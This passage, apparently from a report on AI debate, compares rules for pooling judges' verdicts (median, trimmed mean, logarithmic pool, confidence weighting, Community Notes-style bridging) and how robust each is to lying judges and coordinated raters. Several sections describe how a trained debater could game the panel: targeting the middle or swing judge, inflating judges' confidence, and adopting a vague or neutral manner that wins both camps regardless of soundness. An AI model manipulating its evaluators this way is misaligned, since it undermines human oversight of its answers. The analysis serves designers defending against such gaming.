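Judges with no connection to either debater may also exaggerate. Suppose the judge who reports 0.70 wants the panel's figure to be as close to 0.70 as possible. The average is 0.62, but if the judge reports 1 instead, it rises to 0.68, closer to what the judge wants. If each of the five wants the panel's figure to match their own view, they can settle into reports where the two highest judges say 1, the lowest says 0, and the two who believe 0.60 give numbers that add up to 1. The average is then a reasonable 0.60, but most of the individual reports no longer show what the judges believe.

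Under the median, the same judge gains nothing, because any report above 0.60 leaves the median at 0.60, and a lower report can only keep it there or pull it further from 0.70. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, proved that this is nearly the only kind of rule that gives judges no reason to misreport. Suppose each judge has a favourite figure and likes the outcome less the further it moves from that figure in either direction. Then every strategy-proof rule that treats judges alike, and never picks a result when everyone would prefer another, takes the median of the judges' reports together with a smaller number of fixed extra reports.

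Adding fixed reports, which social choice theorists call phantom voters, can limit how far the middle judge can move the result. Suppose four judges report 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.05. The fifth can set a plain median anywhere from 0.10 to 0.90. If the organisers add fixed reports of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the fifth judge can only move the result between 0.4 and 0.6. When every judge reports 0 or 1, this rule gives the share of judges who reported 1. For questions with two answers, it matches one of the methods that *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) proposes.

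With three or more answers, the judges' median probabilities need not add up to 1. If three judges divide their probability 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 among X, Y and Z, each in a different rotation, the median for every answer is 0.3 and the total is 0.9. Laraki and Varloot solve this for answers that have a natural order, such as how much weight to give age: none, only to break ties, some, or a lot. Each judge gives probabilities for all four. For each cut-off, the panel takes the median of the judges' probabilities that the right answer is at or below it. No judge can move the panel's probability at any cut-off closer to their own by misreporting. The method doesn't cover the original three policies, a lottery, arrival order and priority by age, because they have no natural order.

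Like any strategy-proof rule, a median that keeps judges honest does not stop a debater from changing what they honestly believe.

### The middle judge becomes the target again

Suppose judges A to E report their earlier figures, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, as probabilities for X, and the reward for X's debater is the combined probability. The debater has the same strong argument as before, which raises one judge's log-odds by 1. The table shows how many percentage points this adds to the combined probability, which starts at 50%.

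| Judge persuaded | Average | Logarithmic pool | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 8 | 20 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| E | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Under the median, persuading C gains the debater five times as much as persuading D, and persuading anyone else gains nothing. The fixed reports described above would halve the gain from C, to 10 points. The average spreads the debater's incentive much more evenly across the judges. The median therefore best resists a lying judge but is the most exposed to a debater that finds the middle judge, so designers have to decide which threat worries them more. If they vet judges carefully but debaters can learn who is on the panel, the average may be the better choice. The median is probably better for an open pool with anonymous judges.

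### Guarantees against the worst case

Other researchers look for the formula that does best in the worst case. Most of them assume that the people reporting are honest.

*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2017) considers experts who start from the same probability, see different evidence, update correctly and report truthfully. Whoever combines the reports knows neither the starting probability nor how the evidence arose. The paper measures regret, the extra squared error compared with someone who knows everything the experts know. Always answering 0.5 guarantees a regret of at most 0.25.

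Without further assumptions, no formula guarantees a lower regret. Suppose one expert sees one coin toss, another sees a second, and the question is whether the coins match. Each honestly says 0.5, though together they know the answer. If one of two experts knows everything the other knows and possibly more, the best formula guarantees a regret of at most 0.0225, compared with 0.0625 for the plain average. If the two have independent evidence, a formula that treats the average of their reports as the probability before either saw any evidence guarantees a regret of at most 0.0260.

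With many independent experts, the guarantee gets worse, and the best regret rises back towards 0.25, because the experts' starting point is unknown. If a hundred experts each say 0.6, that is strong evidence for X if they all started at 0.5, but strong evidence against it if they started at 0.7. Judges of the hospital question have no agreed starting point.

Arieli and colleagues also note that if an honest, perfectly rational expert reports 0 or 1, the group should adopt that answer, since such an expert would never claim certainty without proof. Under their assumptions, the logarithmic pool is therefore correct to return 0 when a judge reports 0. Trimming makes sense only if some judges may be lying or overconfident.

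*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) also assumes honest experts, and further assumes that each expert's information adds less the more of the others' information one already has. It scores each formula by the share it can guarantee of the improvement that someone who knew all the evidence would make over the starting estimate. With five experts, following one at random guarantees 20% and averaging guarantees 33.6%. No formula that uses only the reports can guarantee more than 36%. If the starting estimate is known, moving the average further away from it raises the guarantee to 41.2%.

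That last step is risky in a debate. The paper's best multiplier approaches 1.73 for large panels, and it would increase a false report's pull by the same factor. The step also suits judges who hold separate evidence. Dietrich and List give the example of climate experts who each reach 0.9 from private evidence, so the group's probability should be higher than 0.9. For that case they recommend multiplying the probabilities without taking a root, which would turn five judges' reports of 0.60 into 0.88. If a debater had privately told all five judges the same thing, the formula would count one argument five times. Judges who read the same transcript share their evidence, so if they all report 0.60, the panel should report 0.60 too.

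In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2024) model a panel in which some judges may lie. The honest judges are all equally accurate and answer yes or no. Up to k false judges know the truth, see everyone else's answers and coordinate. Guo and Kong prove that if the share of false judges is small enough, and loss is measured as the distance between the panel's figure and the truth, the best rule is a trimmed mean that drops the k highest and k lowest answers. The damage depends on the share of false judges, not their number.

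The share of false judges the rule can tolerate depends on how accurate the honest judges are. If each answer is equally likely to be right and honest judges are right 80% of the time, Guo and Kong's formula allows up to 37.5% of the panel to be false. If honest judges are right 60% of the time, the limit is about 17%, and it falls to zero as their accuracy approaches 50%. Above the limit, the best rule ignores the panel and always gives the same answer. Organisers also have to guess k, and the guarantee worsens roughly in proportion to the error in their guess.

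One test of these rules used 100 image classifiers, plus false ones that always contradicted the majority. The average did well against a few false classifiers and badly against many. A majority vote and a randomised version of the trimmed mean were both right about 96% of the time. Each of the original classifiers was right at least 85% of the time, so the test provides little evidence about an evenly split panel.

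None of this covers judges who report probabilities. Guo and Kong's results for wider settings are mostly negative, showing that a small group of adversaries can do serious damage. Guo and Kong leave the pooling of forecasts to future work. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) describes other papers that relax the assumption of ideal experts, for example by allowing experts to have overlapping information or neglect base rates.

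### A trimmed mean under attack

Banks have tried to manipulate trimmed means. The benchmark interest rates Libor and Euribor were calculated from borrowing rates reported by panels of banks. The administrators dropped the highest and lowest reports and averaged the rest. Some banks misreported because they stood to profit from a different benchmark rate.

*Are interest rate fixings fixed?*, a study by Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, calculated how far up to three banks acting at once could move a benchmark interest rate. A median and a larger panel both reduced the effect substantially compared with the trimmed mean. But researchers in the University of Amsterdam's *UvA economists crack Libor and Euribor scandals as cartels* (2017) concluded that larger groups of banks could have colluded, and that reforms had left the benchmarks open to this. The parallel with AI debate is closest for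 hostile judges who coordinate, because the banks were reporting numbers and nobody was trying to persuade them.

### The lone judge who is right

Trimming removes extreme reports whether the judge is lying or has noticed something the others missed. Suppose the debater for X relies on survival figures, and only one judge, a former nurse, realises they come from patients who were never short of a bed. That judge reports 0.05 and the others report about 0.60. The median and the trimmed mean both discard the most informative report on the panel. On a question of value, the outlier may be the only judge who speaks for the people the policy would harm, and trimming every debate would always exclude that view.

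When the formula drops a judge's report, organisers could ask that judge for a reason, pass it to both debaters and let the panel report again. That would let the panel consider the nurse's point, which the other judges can check. It would also let a hostile judge address the panel, so the debaters should be able to answer.

### Paying judges to be honest

Forecasters usually discourage extreme reports with a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which people expect to earn most by reporting what they believe. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) describes the two standard ones. The quadratic rule pays twice the probability the judge gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. A judge who reports 0.7 earns 0.82 if the event happens and 0.02 if it doesn't. A judge who believes 0.7 expects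 to earn 0.58 by reporting it, but only 0.40 by reporting 1. The logarithmic rule pays the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a judge who reports 0 for an event that then happens loses an unlimited amount.

Neyman and Roughgarden show that each scoring rule has a matching way of pooling. The average matches the quadratic rule, and the logarithmic pool matches the logarithmic rule. Whichever answer is right, the matching pool always scores at least as well as a randomly chosen panel member does on average. This guarantee does not protect against judges who report falsely. For the five original reports, the average beats a random judge by 0.005. When the last judge switches to 0, the margin grows to 0.117, but only because the panel now contains a worse judge.

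All scoring rules need an outcome to score against. Laraki and Varloot rule them out where the event is far in the future or where a wrong decision could be catastrophic. Hospital organisers could score judges on P once survival data came in, but no future event will settle Q. They could score judges on test questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do better, but a judge who forecasts survival well has no special authority on a question of value like Q.

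### Weighting by confidence

Organisers could take votes instead of probabilities and give confident votes more weight. The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists this as an open research question and suggests giving less weight to a judge's less confident choices, or to judges whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy. Weighting by confidence gave the most accurate panels in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, though the questions in that experiment had right answers.

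Averaging probabilities already does something similar. If each vote is weighted by the distance between the judge's probability and 0.5, the weighted vote and the average always give the same verdict. The logarithmic pool instead weights votes by log-odds, which grow without limit as a judge nears certainty. Raising a supporter's probability from 0.95 to 0.99 then changes the result more than raising C's from 0.50 to 0.73.

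A debater could therefore win without changing any votes. Suppose three judges choose Y with 60% confidence each and two choose X with 80%. If each vote counts for its stated confidence, Y wins by 180 to 160. If the debater for X can raise its two supporters to 95%, X wins by 190 to 180. A and B are poor targets under majority voting, but here they become worth persuading. The debater can also gain by making its opponent's supporters less confident. AISI notes that people decide how far to trust an expert partly from tone and apparent confidence, so the debater may not need better evidence to shift judges' confidence. No published experiment appears to have trained debaters against a confidence-weighted panel.

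Designers could limit the gain by capping the weights, so that a judge who claims 99% counts no more than one who claims 80%. They could also compare each judge's confidence with that judge's usual level, so that habitually certain judges don't dominate. Neither measure stops a debater from increasing an ordinary judge's weight by making that judge unusually sure in one debate. Fixing the weights before the debate would, but then a judge who learned something decisive from the arguments would count no more than one who had not followed them.

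## Does requiring agreement across opposed groups stop manipulation?

Whether judges give votes or probabilities, a camp that holds most of the seats can usually decide the verdict. A bridging rule, which requires support from groups that usually disagree, makes it harder for one camp to get an answer accepted on its own. It also makes answers easier to block and changes which judge a debater should target.

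### Two camps on one panel

Suppose nine judges hear the hospital debate. Six usually favour the greatest total benefit and three usually favour equal treatment. All six vote for X, priority for younger patients, and all three vote against it. X wins six to three under majority rule, but it fails under a bridging rule that requires support from more than half of each camp, because nobody in the smaller camp supports it.

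Two of the smaller camp's three members can now block X, which would take five judges under majority rule.

Real camps are rarely so united. Suppose each judge in the larger camp votes for X 80% of the time, and the three judges in the smaller camp vote for X 50%, 30% and 10% of the time. X then wins 84% of debates under majority rule and 18% under the bridging rule. The table shows how many percentage points the strong argument described earlier adds to X's chance of winning. That argument raises one judge's log-odds of voting for X by 1 and doesn't affect the other judges.

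| Judge who hears the argument | Gain under majority rule | Gain under the bridging rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any judge in the larger camp (80%) | 3 | 0.5 |
| Smaller camp, 50% | 4 | 7 |
| Smaller camp, 30% | 4 | 11 |
| Smaller camp, 10% | 2 | 6 |

The best target under the bridging rule is the middle judge of the smaller camp, who is worth more than twenty times as much to a debater as a judge in the larger camp. The debater for Y also gains most from persuading this judge, so both sides would write for the same one of the nine judges. The median judge of the whole panel is in the larger camp and has little value as a target.

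A planted judge also does more damage under the bridging rule than under majority rule. Suppose both camps like X, and each judge has an 80% chance of voting for it. One hostile judge in the smaller camp cuts X's chance of winning from 81% to 58% under the bridging rule, but only from 98% to 94% under majority rule.

### Would a supermajority do the same job?

A designer could require broad support more simply by raising the number of votes an answer needs. The table applies four rules to the same nine judges.

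| Rule | X's chance of winning | Fewest judges who can block X | Can the larger camp pass X alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five votes of nine | 84% | Five | Yes |
| Six votes of nine | 58% | Four | Yes |
| Seven votes of nine | 26% | Three | No |
| More than half of each camp | 18% | Two, both from the smaller camp | No |

The big advantage of a supermajority is that nobody has to decide who belongs to which camp. But it protects the smaller camp only if the threshold exceeds the larger camp's share of the seats. Even then, the debater for X can target whichever opposing judge is easiest to win over, here the one at 50%.

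As the smaller camp shrinks, bridging lets fewer judges block an answer. If one camp makes up a tenth of a large panel, half of that camp, or 5% of all the judges, can block any answer. Under a two-thirds rule, blocking takes about a third of the judges, from any camp.

### How Community Notes measures agreement

The best evidence on bridging comes from fact-checking. On X (formerly Twitter), volunteers in the Community Notes programme write short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears under the post if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful. Meta has since adopted a similar system.

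The platform doesn't sort people into two fixed camps. It places every rater and every note on a line, using nothing except past ratings, so that people who rate the same notes the same way end up close together. It scores "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and models each rating as a sum:

rating = average + rater's tendency + note's quality + viewpoint match

The average is how favourable ratings are overall, and the rater's tendency is how generous or harsh that person is. The viewpoint match is the rater's position on the line multiplied by the note's position, so it is positive when both are on the same side of the middle and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's quality is the favour that the other terms cannot explain. A note appears only if its quality is at least 0.40.

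Good ratings from only one camp do little to raise a note's quality term. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) point out in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that the algorithm penalises large quality values five times as heavily as large viewpoint values. When shared viewpoint could explain a set of good ratings, the model therefore attributes them mostly to viewpoint.

A simplified calculation shows the effect, assuming an overall average of 0.17 (as in the real data), raters who are neither generous nor harsh, and two camps that sit 0.8 on either side of the middle. With many ratings, the quality term is roughly as follows.

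| Who rates the note | Ratings | Quality term |
|---|---|---|
| One camp only | All helpful | 0.20 |
| Both camps | Helpful from one camp, not helpful from the other | 0.33 |
| Both camps | All helpful | 0.83 |

Only the last note appears. Another hundred good ratings from the same camp would leave the first note's score at about 0.20, and the second note would stay near 0.33 even if its supporters outnumbered its critics ten to one.

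### Did it improve on counting votes?

*Birdwatch* (2022), the paper that introduced the algorithm, reports survey evidence that the algorithm was better than a method without bridging at choosing notes that people of varied political affiliations found helpful.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the cross-group requirement with the rule it replaced, which was in effect a supermajority. Until February 28, 2022, a note counted as helpful if at least 84% of its raters said so. Because volunteers choose which notes to rate, a single camp could meet that threshold by supplying nearly all the raters. After the change, a smaller share of notes got any verdict, and those that did had broader support.

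Whether the notes got better is less clear. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from before the change and 80 from after it. The later notes scored higher on average, 28.8 against 15.5, but a gap that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155). The study also compares two periods on a growing platform, so other changes may have contributed to the difference.

### Faking agreement between camps

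When a system infers viewpoints from past ratings, one party can run several accounts whose records make them look like opponents, then have them all support the same note. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) measured how far this could go. The paper discloses that four of its seven authors work on Community Notes for the platform and that a fifth was an intern there.

They used public data from January 2025 and did not experiment on the live site. For each recent note, they estimated the fewest extra ratings that would raise its score above 0.40. Among notes with below-median quality, up to 10.7% needed fewer than ten if the false accounts could appear anywhere on the viewpoint line. The figure was 7.0% when the false accounts were limited to the narrower range that simulated accounts reached. No note that the system had already classed as unhelpful could be raised above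 0.40 with fewer than ten ratings.

These numbers describe the core model without the platform's other safeguards. They also don't account for other people's reactions. A bad note that appears in public tends to attract new ratings and may disappear again. On the other hand, the estimates come from a step-by-step search that can miss easier combinations.

The analysis also found that in rare cases a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's quality term, whereas under simple majority such a rating never helps the note.

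Community Notes already had several defences. It looks for groups of accounts that keep rating the same notes together, and it recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. It also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the line, but this requirement does little against accounts that already pose as both sides.

Selvam and colleagues added a defence that the platform has deployed. The system asks selected contributors to rate notes and recalculates each note's score from those ratings alone. If the new score differs too much from the original, the note stays hidden. An attacker can no longer choose where its ratings count, so it needs many more accounts. Under the researchers' cost model, sampling 1% of raters would raise the cost of manipulating a note a hundredfold from roughly $30, though they did not measure this increase in an attack.

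Organisers of AI debates who use hidden assignment would have most of this benefit from the start, but they would still need to watch new judges. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) note in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the model treats a rater with little history as neutral, and that a neutral rater's opinion carries the most weight in the quality term. A bridging panel should therefore seat only judges whose records are long enough to estimate their viewpoints.

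### Blocking from one side

Opposition from one camp is enough to stop a note, so someone who wants to stop it doesn't have to hide which side they are on. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the platform's published code on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters on 20,000 notes. Some of the simulated raters deliberately marked down helpful notes that leaned one way and rated everything else honestly.

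When these bad raters made up about 20% of all raters, they kept every helpful note they targeted hidden, while notes leaning the other way were unaffected. Fewer bad raters were enough when the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side. In the worst of those cases, about 5% of raters could suppress nine in ten of the targeted notes.

The algorithm filters out raters whose ratings often clash with the final outcome. This fails once there are many bad raters, because they help decide the outcome and so appear to agree with it.

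Even when all raters were honest, the algorithm typically left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished. In a small test where everyone rated every note, it missed just 1.3%, so most of the problem seems to come from missing ratings. These rates all depend on the simulation's assumption that each note has a true helpfulness, which the researchers set, but a contested question has no such value to set.

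There is one reported case of people doing this in an election. The publication Indicator found that five accounts active during the 2024 UK general election rated down 97% of the corrective notes on 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts tied to the Conservative Party. The five accounts also repeatedly posted notes saying no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. An unusually high share of the corrections on those posts stopped being visible.

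The pattern fits a blocking strategy, but it does not prove that the five accounts caused the losses, since other Conservative supporters may have rated the same notes down. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts, and some of their objections were reasonable.

Ordinary disagreement can have much the same effect. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 publicly displayed notes and found that 30.2% later disappeared. Ratings jumped by 39% as soon as a note appeared, and raters who usually disagreed with its author turned more negative. These opponents cast only 7.9% of the ratings in the hours around a note's appearance. When the researchers reran the algorithm without them, the notes that had disappeared gained the most.

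The data can't show whether those opponents had organised themselves, but this makes no difference under a bridging rule, which gives honest and hired objectors the same veto.

### Who decides where the camps divide?

Whoever sorts the judges has a power close to agenda control, because X can pass or fail on the same votes depending on who is in which camp. In the earlier example, nine judges split six to three for X. If the three objectors form the smaller camp, X fails. But the designers could sort by some other difference that puts two objectors in the camp of six and one in the camp of three. X then wins four to two in one camp and two to one in the other, and passes.

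Community Notes places raters on a single scale, which mostly separates left from right. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted its basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second division that is largely independent of politics. They interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

They then looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right. The platform had published 71.5% of those nearest the middle of the second division and only 11.7% of those furthest from it. The one-line model treats the notes furthest from the middle as just less popular. Some may deserve that treatment, and Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether the platform should publish them.

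Adding more lines also has drawbacks. Selvam and colleagues warn that a richer model might start bridging differences in tone or humour that have nothing to do with people's real disagreements. Goyal and colleagues note that most raters score fewer than 1% of notes, which leaves little data for placing people on extra lines. Andreou and Sirivianos found that a second line improved predictions of ratings the model hadn't seen, while a third added little, which partly answers these concerns.

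On the hospital panel, judges who disagree about whether to favor total benefit or equal treatment may also disagree about whether doctors would apply any rule fairly. Sorting judges by the first question alone could produce two camps that both trust doctors. Sorting them by both questions would produce four camps. On a panel of nine, one of those camps might have only two members, either of whom could then block X.

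Agreement between camps also means less if judges have a reason to fake it. In September 2022 the platform began tying contributors' right to write notes to how often their ratings matched the final outcome. In *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side of the line then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who rated both before and after, viewpoint also became a weaker predictor of their votes. The researchers conclude that people in the minority were conforming.

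Bertani and colleagues saw a similar softening in the months before that, just after bridging began, and suggest that raters were looking beyond their own side. It's impossible to tell from ratings alone whether someone has been persuaded or has learned what the system rewards. Designers of a debate panel can avoid this ambiguity by not rewarding judges for agreeing with the result.

Giving some judges more weight raises the same concern. Goyal and colleagues propose giving more influence to raters whose ratings, once viewpoint is removed, track everyone else's. In tests, this reached the same accuracy with 26–40% fewer ratings, and simulated attacks moved the scores less. But a judge who notices something the others miss would lose influence. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how consistent their own judgments are, so that a consistent dissenter keeps influence.

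### When there is no verdict

In the updated data for *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), which run from 2024 to June 2026, 87.1% of notes had no ruling yet and were waiting for more ratings, while 9.4% counted as helpful. Some of these waiting notes had too few raters, but others had plenty. According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, the system holds back notes whose early support is sharply one-sided, even if most of their ratings are positive.

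If there is no verdict, the post stays uncorrected, so whoever benefits from the status quo wins by default. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that the watchdog NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the false claims it had identified about the US midterm elections. That figure doesn't separate notes that one side blocked from notes that nobody wrote or rated, so bridging may explain only some of the missing notes.

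The invented panel has the same problem. With the probabilities given earlier, X wins both camps in 18% of debates and Y in about 1%. The other 81% end in deadlock, where the outcome depends on the organisers' rule. If the hospital keeps its existing policy after a deadlock, and that policy is Y, then Y prevails in 82% of debates with hardly any support in the larger camp.

Training makes the choice harder, because every debate needs a score.

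| What a deadlock earns | What debaters would tend to learn |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and the debate doesn't count | Little, since four debates in five produce no reward |
| Half the reward for each side | To hold one camp when winning both looks unlikely |
| Full reward for the side defending existing policy | For the defender, to secure one camp's veto |
| The average of the two camps' vote shares | To win votes anywhere, though a vote in the smaller camp counts double |

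The last option always gives a score, and it stops the larger camp from outweighing the smaller one. But a debater can make up for losing one camp by winning the other overwhelmingly, which bridging was supposed to prevent. A designer might reasonably train on that score and keep the stricter rule for deciding which answers to act on.

### Answers that offend nobody

A bridging rule favors claims that both camps can accept, whether or not they are true. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) gives an example from the Los Angeles mayoral election. Influencers claimed that officials had rigged the count, and the Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement all disputed the claim. People and AI systems submitted corrections, but none passed the rating process.

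AI systems are already good at writing for this kind of vote. R Street Institute studied seven months of notes from 24 AI accounts, which the platform began admitting in 2025. Raters approved 18.0% of the AI notes for display, compared with 8.9% of human ones. On political topics, they approved 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human ones. Raters praised the AI notes for being direct, well sourced and neutral in tone.

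None of this shows manipulation, and the AI accounts may have picked easier posts. Nobody appears to have trained debaters against a bridging panel. But a reward that depended on winning over both camps would strongly encourage a debater to learn the same neutral manner, whether or not its case was sound.

A debater that could write its own answer would also have a reason to be vague. "Doctors should consider age alongside all other relevant factors" might easily gain support from both camps, but the staff would still not know who gets the last bed. Organisers can guard against this by requiring each answer to settle a fixed list of test cases, such as ten pairs of patients competing for one bed, and by showing the judges those results along with the arguments.

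A bridging rule also doesn't protect against a mistake that both camps share. If judges on each side wrongly believe that patients over seventy almost never survive intensive care, a debater for X can use that belief to persuade both camps, and the rule will count the result as agreement across the divide.
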